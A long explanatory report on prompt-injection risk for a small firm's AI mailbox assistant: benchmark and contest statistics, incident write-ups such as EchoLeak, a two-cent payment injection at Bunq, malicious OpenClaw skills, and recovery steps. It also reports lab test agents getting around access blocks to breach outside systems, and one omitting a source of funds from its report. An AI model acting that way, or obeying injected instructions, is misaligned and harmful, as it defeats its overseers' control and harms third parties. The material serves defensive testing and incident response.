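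When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate for the five goals rose from 57% to 80%. A language model's output varies from run to run, so an attacker who fails once may succeed with the same text later.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long obsolete, and AgentDojo has grown since. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 test cases. It also describes a control in which the user asks directly for what the attacker wants. If the assistant can't do it even then, its failure under attack isn't evidence of resistance. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses the same four workplaces to study whether 13 models compare the same way when the attack arrives by a different route. The models run at "temperature zero", so they choose the most likely next token almost every time. This reduces random variation in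 the comparison, but it can't show how much an attacker gains by sending the same email 25 times.

### A competition with 464 attackers

Gray Swan, the company behind several of these benchmarks, has also paid members of the public to find attacks. In spring 2025, it ran a month-long contest with the UK AI Security Institute in which participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times (Gray Swan, 2025). A second contest dealt only with indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The paper's co-authors include staff of CAISI, the UK institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

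The organisers prepared 41 scenarios. The assistant used ordinary tools in 18, wrote code in 15, and operated a screen in 8. Participants saw the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to make the assistant take. They could write text in only one place, such as an email that the assistant was about to read. The assistant then had one turn, in which it could make several tool calls. In one scenario, participants had to get the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss the deadline.

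In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the assistant took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. Code checked the action, and a language model scored the answer. AgentDojo does not require concealment, and it does not cover coding or operating a screen.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Each of the 13 models failed at least once. The most and least resistant models compare as follows:

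| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 12,000 | about 19,600 |
| Successful attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios in which any attempt succeeded | 13 of 37 (35%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |

A typical attack attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 has a 0.5% chance of working, but a crowd of motivated people has a 35% chance of finding a way into a given scenario. Both figures are correct attack success rates, and a vendor that reports only the first leaves out the one that matters against a persistent attacker.

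Even the 0.5% figure needs careful interpretation, because the attempts include rough drafts. Participants tried a text, looked at the reply, and asked for a verdict only when they thought the attack had worked. When Dziemian and colleagues later reran a selection of the successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally worked against, at least half worked again. If a criminal sends the wholesaler a finished attack of this kind, *q* for that email could be nearer 50% than 0.5%.

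The measured rates are also lower because an attack counts as a success only if the assistant hides the harmful action. About 16% of attempts got Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the harmful action, and it also hid the action in about half of those cases. A leaked customer list harms the wholesaler whether or not the assistant mentions it, so the 16% rate is the relevant one for leaks.

Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, a resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A buyer can't judge resistance from a model's general ability. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation with scores on a science test (*r* = −0.31), which with 13 models could easily be chance.

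They call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because a real attacker would rarely see the conversation or know the names of the tools. That claim goes too far. The participants' knowledge raises the rates, but the rough drafts and the concealment rule lower them, and someone with more time might find better attacks. The organisers also switched off the filters that some vendors put around their models, and most of the models ran without step-by-step reasoning. The results therefore describe the models rather than the product the wholesaler would be buying.

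CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that security tests have to keep changing as attackers do. Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection, 2026). A newer contest with larger prizes targets agents in the software that customers use, so its results should be closer to what a buyer needs.

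### Current figures and how developers obtain them

Developers publish such results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. Anthropic's May 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.7 came from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. Anthropic has since replaced that benchmark because, as TechFeed reports, its models had nearly reached the best possible score. The newer benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models had also already saturated the commonly used older tests.

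Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the newer benchmark's results for Claude Opus 5, released in July. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's own October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which are 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection. The most recent independent results are in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 78 model releases. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's prompt injection figures.

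| Model | Who published the figure | What counts as one success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic, May 2026 | One attempt works | 0.1% |
| | | Any of 100 adaptive attempts works | 5–6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | One attempt works | 0.2% |
| | | Any of 15 attempts works | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic, July 2026 | Any of 15 attempts works | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, October 2026 | The model fails a test of indirect injection | 2.87% |
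| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan, December 2026 | Any of 15 attacks works | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan, December 2026 | Any of 15 attacks works | 94.3% |

The last column is not a reliable ranking of the models. Claude Opus 5 has a higher single-attempt rate than Opus 4.7, but it faced a harder benchmark. On that benchmark, the older Opus 4.8 had rates of 0.5% and 5.5%, so Opus 5 was an improvement. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon have similar figures but may not be equally resistant. If OpenAI's figure is a rate per attack, at least one of 15 independent attacks of that kind would succeed 35% of the time.

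VentureBeat's June 2026 comparison of the developers' published documents showed other differences in their methods. Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.8 on tool use, coding, operating a computer and browsing. OpenAI had tested GPT-5.5 only on its connectors to outside services, using known attacks. Meta had used AgentDojo, and Google had published no injection test for Gemini. A firm that chose its assistant from these documents would have been comparing how thoroughly each company had looked for problems.

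Gray Swan's tracker fixes part of this by giving every model the same tests and keeping them private so that developers can't train on them. Its figure is the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks works, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. But Gray Swan takes its attacks from its competitions, so people may have written many of them against older models. In the 2025 contest, attacks on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones, which suggests an old stock of attacks will make a new, resistant model look better than it is. Developers also receive the competition's successful attacks on their own models, and may train later models on texts much like those in the private tests.

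Gemini 4 Argon had one of the two lowest attack success rates in the tracker, at 2.3%, but Kurakin and colleagues' cooperating agents succeeded against it in 34% of scenarios. The goals and budgets differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of adaptation alone.

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security vendor PromptArmor, uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor claimed that its benchmark was the only known one with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. A few weeks later, Gray Swan published a 2.5% attack success rate for the same model, which shows how quickly such claims go out of date.

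### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

P(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

With *q* = 0.1% and *k* = 100, this gives 9.5%. Anthropic observed 5–6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The same comparison is possible for three other Claude models, including Opus 4.5, whose results on a Gray Swan benchmark appear in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*:

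| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The observed figure is always lower than it would be if attempts were independent. For Opus 4.7, the gap proves little by itself because 0.1% is a rounded number, and a true rate of 0.057% would give 5.5% even with independent attempts. Rounding can't explain the gap for Opus 4.5, where the predicted figure is 99% and the observed figure is 63%.

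The likely explanation is that some scenarios are harder to attack than others. If 50 attempts have failed in one scenario, it is probably a hard one, and the next 50 will probably fail too. CAISI's five goals show the same pattern. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, practically every attack would have succeeded within 25 tries, but the average success rate was only 80%. A rate higher than independent attempts would produce would suggest that attackers learn from their failures. The 100 attempts on Opus 4.7 were adaptive, so some learning probably took place, but not enough to outweigh the differences between scenarios.

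This matters for the wholesaler because it has only one mailbox. Suppose a model resists every attack in 92 of 100 scenarios and fails against 1.25% of attempts in the other eight. Its average failure rate is 0.1%, and after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in 5.7% of scenarios, close to what Anthropic observed. *q* is zero for a firm in one of the 92 scenarios, but 1.25% for a firm in one of the eight, which is five times the wholesaler's limit. The wholesaler can't tell from the published average which kind of firm it is, so somebody has to test the wholesaler's own set-up.

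### When no attack succeeds

Claude Opus 5 working in a browser had a success rate of zero across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Zero successes don't mean zero risk. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent trials is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any *q* for which this chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

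*q* = 3 / *n*,

which is the upper end of what the test allows with 95% confidence. For 129 scenarios it is about 2.3%. To support the wholesaler's limit of 0.25%, a tester needs 1,200 trials without a success. A vendor who claims fewer than one success in 10,000 needs about 30,000.

Repeating the same scenario is cheaper than writing a new one, but it adds less information. For *n* trials made up of *m* repeats per scenario, survey statisticians use an effective number of trials,

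*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *ρ* is 0 if the repeats are independent and 1 if they always agree. The 720 unsuccessful attacks on Claude Code's auto mode, for example, were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios. If *ρ* is 0, the upper limit is 3/720, or 0.4%. If *ρ* is 0.5, there are only about 131 effective trials and the limit is 2.3%. If *ρ* is 1, it is 4.2%. Data with no successes can't reveal *ρ*, so a cautious reader should assume it is high.

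No number of trials protects a firm against attacks unlike those in the test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a security researcher soon attacked auto mode in a different way and, in a small sample, succeeded roughly 60–80% of the time. This doesn't contradict the earlier result of zero, because the 3/*n* rule applies only to further attacks from the same source.

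Confidence intervals from contests are too narrow for a similar reason. Dziemian and colleagues report a rate of 4.82% for scenarios with ordinary tools, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. This interval appears to have been calculated as if every attempt were independent, but a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, and many attempts were variations on one idea. A new contest with other participants could easily give 3% or 7%.

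### A year of hostile email

Suppose the mailbox assistant receives two hostile emails a day and each succeeds with probability 0.1%. It can then expect

2 × 365 × 0.001 = 0.73

successes a year, and the chance of at least one is about 52%. A rate that sounds negligible for a single email becomes roughly a coin toss over a year. In one of the eight weak scenarios, with *q* at 1.25%, the firm could expect about nine successes a year.

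The expected loss depends on how much damage one successful attack can do. If a hostile email can produce only one draft of $2,000, and the bookkeeper approves it, the expected loss is about $120 a month, well within the $500 the wholesaler will accept. If one email can make the assistant use up the month's $20,000 allowance on false drafts, the expected loss is about $1,200. A rule in the banking software that allows one draft per message would therefore reduce the expected loss more than halving *q* would.

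These sums assume that the senders resemble the testers, and there are several reasons why they might not. A benchmark gives each type of attack a fixed share of the trials. Its result is an average,

*q* = *w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*q*ₙ,

where *q*ᵢ is the success rate of attack *i* and *w*ᵢ its share. A fraudster isn't bound by those shares, and will use whichever attack works best. If that attack succeeds half the time, the average over all the others is irrelevant.

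Successful attacks outside the laboratory will probably also come in clusters, because an attacker can send one working email to every firm that uses the same model. An average of 0.73 successes a year might then mean three years with none, followed by several false drafts in one week. The yearly average does not show this clustering, but the monthly cap limits the damage in such a week.

Other differences may make the real success rate lower for an ordinary small firm like the wholesaler than in a contest. Most strangers don't know which model the firm uses or what its tools are called, and many hostile emails will be old texts that current models ignore. Testers also get immediate feedback on every attempt, while a fraudster may hear nothing for weeks. This reasoning doesn't cover a dishonest supplier who knows the bookkeeper and can send a plausible invoice every month, and few benchmarks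 include such an attacker.

### What a test report should state

Before the assistant goes to work, the wholesaler should ask the vendor for a test report with six entries:

| Entry | What it might contain for the mailbox assistant |
|---|---|
| System as deployed | Model version, standing instructions, tools, guardrails and bank limits, exactly as the firm will run them |
| Attackers | Who they were, what they knew about the defences, what feedback they got and how long they worked |
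| Attempts | 60 scenarios with 20 attempts each, with successes counted per attempt and per scenario |
| Utility | Correct drafts from 300 genuine invoices, with and without hostile messages in the mailbox |
| Severity | Every success, with the largest loss it could have caused |
| Retesting | Which changes make the results invalid, and the date of the next test |

A result for the bare model doesn't show how secure the whole product is. The product may be safer because it has filters and limits the model lacks, or less safe because its tools and instructions create openings that no benchmark tested. Testers should therefore attack the whole system and record where each attempt stopped. If the assistant followed the instructions in 30 hostile invoices and the banking software rejected all 30 draft payments, the firm lost no money, but it learned that it depends entirely on the bank's settings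 to stop such payments.

The attackers should know the defences and be able to revise their attacks after each failure. Testing should combine automated search with human testers, and the report should give the success rate of the best attack found as well as the average. At least one tester should play the dishonest supplier, using a genuine account and an inflated amount.

If none of 1,200 attack attempts succeeds, the upper limit on the true success rate is 0.25% if all the attempts were independent, and 5% if the 20 attempts in each scenario always had the same result. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore add scenarios before adding repeats. A small firm can't pay for thousands of trials, but the vendor can spread their cost over all its customers. The firm can then check a few dozen cases in its own mailbox.

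The utility and attack figures have to come from the same configuration. Otherwise a vendor could measure security with a strict filter and utility with a loose one. The report should also count invoices that the assistant set aside because of an attack on another message, since suppliers will notice those first.

The report should list each successful attack separately, because counting a leaked customer list and a misfiled complaint as "two successes" hides the difference in severity. It should also list attacks that got partway, since a later model may be able to finish them.

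The vendor needs to test again whenever the model version, tools, permissions or standing instructions change, and periodically even if they don't. It can save the attacks that succeeded or nearly succeeded and rerun them automatically after every update. If an old attack works again, the update has weakened a defence and shouldn't reach the wholesaler until the vendor has fixed that defence. If none works, the vendor still needs people to look for new attacks, because developers may have trained the new model on the exact text of the saved ones.

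## Incident reports, detection and recovery

Even a thorough test covers only the attacks the testers thought of. Incident reports on products in everyday use describe failures that nobody had tested for and record how long people took to notice them.

### An email and a two-cent payment

The best-documented case closely resembles the wholesaler's mailbox. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, and named it EchoLeak. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain that Copilot could read every email and file its user could read. An outsider only had to send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that email along with internal files. The instructions then made Copilot put confidential information into a web address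 in its answer. The employee's app fetched that address automatically, so the information left the company without the employee clicking anything.

Three protections failed. An injection classifier classified the email as ordinary business text, a filter for outside links missed the type of link in the answer, and a list of approved domains included a Microsoft service that forwarded requests to other servers. Anthropic later had a similar problem with Cowork's list. Copilot had no rule that separated strangers' text from confidential files, and no reliable block on automatic requests to outside servers.

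Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to install anything, and Aim Security published its findings in June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a product in use. But only researchers are known to have carried it out, and Microsoft found no evidence of real attacks. The strength of that evidence depends on whether Microsoft's logs would have recorded an attack.

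A narrower assistant failed in a similar way in 2026. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test of the in-app assistant at Bunq, a European digital bank. The assistant could read a customer's transactions and answer questions about them. The researchers sent a customer €0.02 with instructions for the assistant in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant displayed a fake request from the bank to log in again.

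Bunq had guardrails, but the description looked harmless on its own. The bank let text from strangers into the model's context even when the question didn't require it. This was a controlled test, so no customer lost money, and the researchers confirmed that Bunq's changes fixed the flaw. The researchers work for Blue41, which sells protection for AI agents, and the article is their own account.

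The Bunq case shows a gap in the wholesaler's plans. The firm limited the reference line on outgoing payments to eight digits, but it can't limit what other people write on incoming ones. If the assistant compares the month's payments with the bank statement, anyone who sends the firm two cents can put text in front of the model. The firm should remove the description column before giving the model the statement, and keep only the dates, amounts and account numbers.

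### Malicious add-ons and instruction files

OpenClaw is a free personal assistant that people run on their own computers. Users can extend it with add-ons called skills from a public registry, ClawHub. A skill contains instructions for the model and often code, and according to OpenClaw, skills run with access to the user's tools and data. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 harmful skills between 27 January and 1 February. Many posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency or managing social media.

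No barrier separated the add-on from the rest of the assistant's access. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, a malicious add-on had complete control over the agent's identity once installed, including accounts where the user was already logged in. The total damage is unknown. Techlomedia's *Over 1,100 Malicious Skills Found on OpenClaw Marketplace* reports that one publisher's 314 harmful packages had nearly 7,000 downloads, but not every download necessarily led to a stolen password.

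OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, check every add-on when its author publishes it and again each day. OpenClaw warned in its announcement that a scan may miss an add-on that merely tells the agent, in ordinary language, to do something harmful. TechRadar's *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* reports that Unit 42 later found five more malicious add-ons, two of which delivered password-stealing malware. Scanning reduces the number of bad add-ons but doesn't limit what the ones it misses can do.

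Most of these attacks were fairly conventional. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examines 703 malicious add-ons from ClawHub, of which 607 (86.3%) included instructions for the user or the agent to install another program first, supposedly because the add-on needed it. An assistant that can't install software could not have carried out that step, even if its model had tried to follow the instruction.

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (October 2026) reported that the security company Forever had found a planted instruction file on a customer's computer. Coding agents look for such files in the folder where they work and treat them as guidance from the developer. This one contained instructions for OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious package, but Forever's software stopped the attack before it did any harm. Nobody knows how the file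 got there, but a website can save one to the Downloads folder without asking the user.

The agent could install software and change its own settings, so the attacker's command would have run in every later session. NVIDIA's ban on writing to configuration files addresses this problem. In Forever's tests, Codex followed the file in more than 90% of attempts, and Claude Code followed a different file, aimed at the user's login, in about half. The public library that hosted the package has removed it, but an attacker can publish another, so the agent also needs a limit on changing its settings.

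### How common such attacks are

A single case can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happens. It can't show how often it happens, because somebody has to notice the failure and then decide to publish it:

published cases = incidents × P(someone notices) × P(someone publishes, given that they noticed).

Five published cases could come from ten incidents if half become public, or from 5,000 if one in a thousand does. Researchers also look hardest at well-known products, so a long list of flaws in Copilot doesn't show that it is less secure than a product nobody has examined.

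Even direct counts can differ enormously. Published estimates of the share of malicious add-ons for assistants include:

| Who counted | What they counted | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 2,857 add-ons on ClawHub | 341 (12%) |
| Bitdefender | Add-ons from OpenClaw's first few weeks | About 17% |
| Cisco | ClawHub | Over 800 (about 20%) |
| Academic researchers | 98,380 add-ons from several registries | 157 (0.16%) |

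*SKILLLITE* (2026) cites both Cisco's figure and the academic one. The academic study, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), counted an add-on only after verifying its malicious behaviour, and left out add-ons that were just carelessly written. That probably explains part of the difference. Another part comes from a single group of criminals. Underhill (2026) reports in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* that 335 of the 341 malicious add-ons Koi counted apparently belonged to one campaign. Without that campaign, six of the remaining 2,522 add-ons were malicious, or 0.24%, which is close to the academic figure. The 12% therefore describes one registry during one attack, and a user who installed an add-on in a quieter month faced a much smaller risk.

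In April 2026 Google published the results of a much larger search, which looked for instructions planted on public web pages. It used Common Crawl, which archives two to three billion pages from the English-speaking web each month. Software first searched for typical phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. Google's Gemini model then classified each suspicious passage by its purpose and by whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. Most of the early matches were articles and research papers about prompt injection.

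The remaining instructions had several purposes:

- pranks, such as making an assistant change its tone;
- guidance on how to summarise a page;
- promotion of a business over its competitors;
- attempts to keep AI agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading;
- attempts to steal data, of which Google found only a few;
- attempts to delete the files on a user's computer.

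Most of the malicious ones were crude, and many looked like experiments by individual website owners. But Google reports that the number in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though it doesn't give the number of pages. At that pace the number would triple in a year, but three months of data are weak evidence for a yearly forecast. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency, so some attackers now have a clear financial motive.

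These figures count attempted attacks. A planted instruction succeeds only if an assistant opens the page, follows the instruction and has a tool that can carry it out, and if no limit blocks the action. If 1,000 assistants visit a page, 1% follow its instructions, and one in ten of those can make payments, the attacker gets one payment. A page that no assistant visits gets the attacker nothing, but Google counts both pages the same way.

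The search also misses attacks that avoid the usual phrases, as the one on Bunq did, and it doesn't cover private mailboxes or most social media. Its results are therefore little help in estimating how many hostile emails the wholesaler will receive. The firm can learn more by counting the suspicious messages in its own mailbox for a few months.

### Breaches by laboratories' test agents

In 2026 several agents that AI laboratories were testing broke into other organisations' systems without anyone telling them to. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) counts about 30 disclosed incidents at the laboratories. In one, OpenAI was evaluating an internal model by having it research public spending on medicines. The agent got around repeated blocks on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and reached non-public files.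 *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the material included health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The Australian government is still investigating a claim that the agent also wrote files to an internal server.

These cases are a poor basis for estimating the wholesaler's risk. The agents were highly capable, had a wide range of tools and long tasks, and often ran without the safeguards of a finished product. The mailbox assistant has no web access and can't run programs, so it can't search another organisation's website for a way in.

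The tendency behind the breaches, to treat a block as an obstacle to the task, is more relevant because an agent may treat a payment cap the same way, for example by splitting an invoice. The gym-booking assistant that the Australian Signals Directorate described was an ordinary product, and it also got around a rule to complete its user's request. The wholesaler's limits therefore have to hold even when the assistant tries to get around them.

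### Weeks before anyone notices

The breaches also provide some of the best evidence on detection. OpenAI's agent reached the Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, according to documents from the Australian parliament cited in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). So the company took up to 55 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to tell the agency.

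The agency then lost some time too. OpenAI had emailed a public mailbox that staff checked once a day and that often received hoaxes. The agency passed the matter to Australia's national cyber security centre five days after the email. The government's own systems had not raised the alarm in June either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation will examine why.

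Other delays in detection were comparable. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes a test agent that spent someone else's test currency, which has no monetary value, on 26 June. OpenAI found out on 25 September, 91 days later. The agent's final report had left out where the funds came from. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites unnamed sources who said OpenAI took a week to notice the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

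These are only the cases that somebody eventually discovered, so we can't infer a typical detection delay from them. But they show that a company with many security specialists can overlook its own agent's actions for weeks. A small firm wouldn't necessarily notice sooner just because its assistant is simpler.

The longer a fraud goes undetected, the more the wholesaler can lose under its monthly cap. If false drafts had started on 18 June and the bookkeeper had approved them all until 10 September, the firm could have lost $20,000 in each of four calendar months, or $80,000 in total. If someone compares payments with orders every week, a fraud can run for at most about seven days. Those days can fall in no more than two calendar months, so the maximum loss drops to $40,000. Applying the cap to any 30 days, instead of each calendar month, would reduce it to $20,000. Someone other than the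 bookkeeper should make the comparison, because the bookkeeper may repeat the mistake that let the payment through.

### What recovery requires

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. CISA, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, said they focus on unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards" and other high-risk systems. A firm that uses a finished assistant can still adopt many of them.

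The Medicare breach fits their definition of a control incident. EchoLeak, the Bunq test and the planted instruction file don't, because the definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection. This distinction helps a developer investigate a model's behaviour, but it is little help to the firm when the bookkeeper finds a wrong payment and nobody knows the cause yet. The firm needs first steps that work whether or not prompt injection was the cause.

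It needs five things in place before anything goes wrong:

| Requirement | At the wholesaler |
|---|---|
| Logs that the assistant can't alter | The mail server and the banking software keep their own records, and the assistant's account can't edit them |
| Credentials that the firm can revoke | The assistant has its own access to the bank, which the owner can cancel without locking out the bookkeeper |
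| Actions that the firm can reverse | The assistant creates drafts and moves messages but never deletes anything |
| A shutdown that staff have tested | Twice a year the owner switches the assistant off, and the bookkeeper pays invoices by hand for a day |
| Checks before a restart | The firm keeps a set of old invoices, including hostile ones, with the correct result for each |

The logs have to be independent because the assistant's own account may be incomplete. OpenAI's test agent left the source of its funds out of its report, and the EchoLeak email contained an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email in its answer. National Law Review, summarising the practices, lists time-stamped records that are hard to tamper with and detailed enough to reconstruct every tool call. The agencies also want organisations to keep records of calls that the software rejected, because ten refused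 attempts to read a supplier's bank details, for example, may be the first sign of an attack.

How to manage logs for AI systems is still unsettled. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to examine how its general guidance on log management should change to cover these systems. The model's inputs and outputs are probably on the vendor's servers, so the wholesaler should ask now which records the vendor keeps, for how long, and how quickly a customer can get them.

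If the owner closes the assistant's window but its bank credential remains valid, an attacker who has copied the credential can keep creating drafts. A bookkeeper in a hurry might also approve drafts that were already waiting before the shutdown. The shutdown test should therefore include cancelling the credential, confirming that the bank refuses it, and putting a hold on every open draft.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice for cyberattacks in general. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery*, its technology chief for the economy and society recommends practising shutdowns, restarts and rebuilding from backups. He considers realistic exercises more useful than discussing a plan. A firm with fifteen staff could work for one afternoon without the assistant to find out whether anyone still remembers how to enter a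 payment.

### Recovering from one wrong payment draft

Suppose the bookkeeper notices on Thursday that a draft from Tuesday would pay a supplier $1,900 for an order worth $190. The bank hasn't sent the money. The firm could proceed as follows:

1. **Stop the assistant.** The owner cancels its access to the bank and the mailbox and holds all open drafts. The bookkeeper rejects the wrong draft but doesn't delete it, because it is evidence, and pays urgent invoices by hand.
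2. **Save the evidence.** The owner keeps the original message, its attachment and the logs, and asks the vendor to preserve the model version, standing instructions and tool calls from Tuesday.
3. **Find the cause.** If the invoice states $1,900, the assistant copied it correctly, and the bookkeeper calls the supplier on the number already on file to ask whether this is a mistake or someone else's forgery. If the invoice states $190, the assistant misread it or followed other text in the message.
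4. **Look for more.** Someone other than the bookkeeper compares every payment since the last reliable check with its order. The vendor checks whether other customers with the same version had similar errors.
5. **Repair and replay.** The firm adds the missing limit, and the vendor runs Tuesday's message again in a test copy.
6. **Restart.** The owner confirms that the logs, the caps and the shutdown work, issues a new credential, and writes down which risk remains.

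Finding the cause may take several runs, because a model can respond differently to the same message. The vendor could run the original message 20 times, then run it 20 more times with the suspicious text removed. If the wrong amount appears in 15 of the first 20 runs and none of the second 20, the text almost certainly caused it. If it appears about equally often in both sets, the invoice's layout is a more likely explanation. The vendor should run these tests without live access to the bank, or they could create more false drafts.

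How many replays the firm needs after the repair depends on what it changed. If the banking software now rejects any draft that exceeds its order, one replay is enough to confirm that the rule blocks this draft. The firm should also try some genuine invoices, because the new rule might reject one that includes a delivery charge. If the vendor only adjusted a classifier or the model's instructions, the failure rate on this message could still be about 5% even after 60 replays without an error.

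If the bank has already sent the money, the bookkeeper should call the bank before investigating, since an early recall is more likely to succeed. An honest supplier can refund the extra $1,710 or deduct it from the next invoice. If a criminal wrote from the supplier's email account, the firm should also warn the supplier by phone, because the supplier's other customers may have received the same invoice.

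## What experts, companies and standards bodies ask for before deployment

In early 2026 NIST asked developers, users and critics of AI agents what precautions to take before deploying them. The replies have enough in common to suggest a minimum set, but the respondents disagree about who is responsible for these precautions and whether they should be mandatory.

### What NIST asked and who answered

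From 8 January to 9 March, NIST took comments on threats to agents, security practices, assessment methods, limits on where agents can act, and further needs such as research. It asked, for example, how mature each control was, whether operators could undo an agent's unwanted actions, and what model developers should tell the companies that build on their models.

More than 930 organisations and individuals replied, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a Technology Policy Institute review of the filings, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) count over 80 substantive ones from AI developers, banks, security companies, trade associations and universities, among others.

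NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that security worries hold back adoption. Respondents also widely agreed that familiar cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to explain how to implement those principles, help organisations share information, and promote standards.

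Some of this agreement is probably due to NIST's questions. NIST asked which threats were unique to agents and how much security problems were slowing adoption, so people who thought ordinary software security was enough had less reason to respond.

Respondents were also self-selected, and many sell agents or defences. Okta, which sells identity software, wants every agent to have its own digital identity. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, proposes a security centre that learns how agents normally behave and isolates suspicious ones. Both ideas may be good, but they also serve the companies' commercial interests. An admission against a respondent's own interest is more convincing. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from a non-profit that AI developers support, calls prompt injection a "currently unsolved weakness" of language models.

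The replies aren't independent of each other either, and repeated citations of the same experiment don't add evidence. Several replies rely on the same few sources, such as the British article explaining why prompt injection differs from SQL injection. Others cite adaptive attacks that beat defences more than 90% of the time, probably the experiments by Nasr and colleagues.

Expert agreement is a good guide to minimum practice. If banks, developers and their critics all recommend least privilege, a firm needs a strong reason to ignore it. But agreement doesn't show how much a precaution reduces losses, or whether a particular firm has applied it properly. For example, several respondents recommend human approval for consequential actions, but paid testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

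### Guidance or minimum requirements

According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new one. Amazon and Microsoft took this position. NIST already publishes a large catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and could add a supplement (an "overlay") for agents. A bank that already follows the catalogue would then need to implement only the additions.

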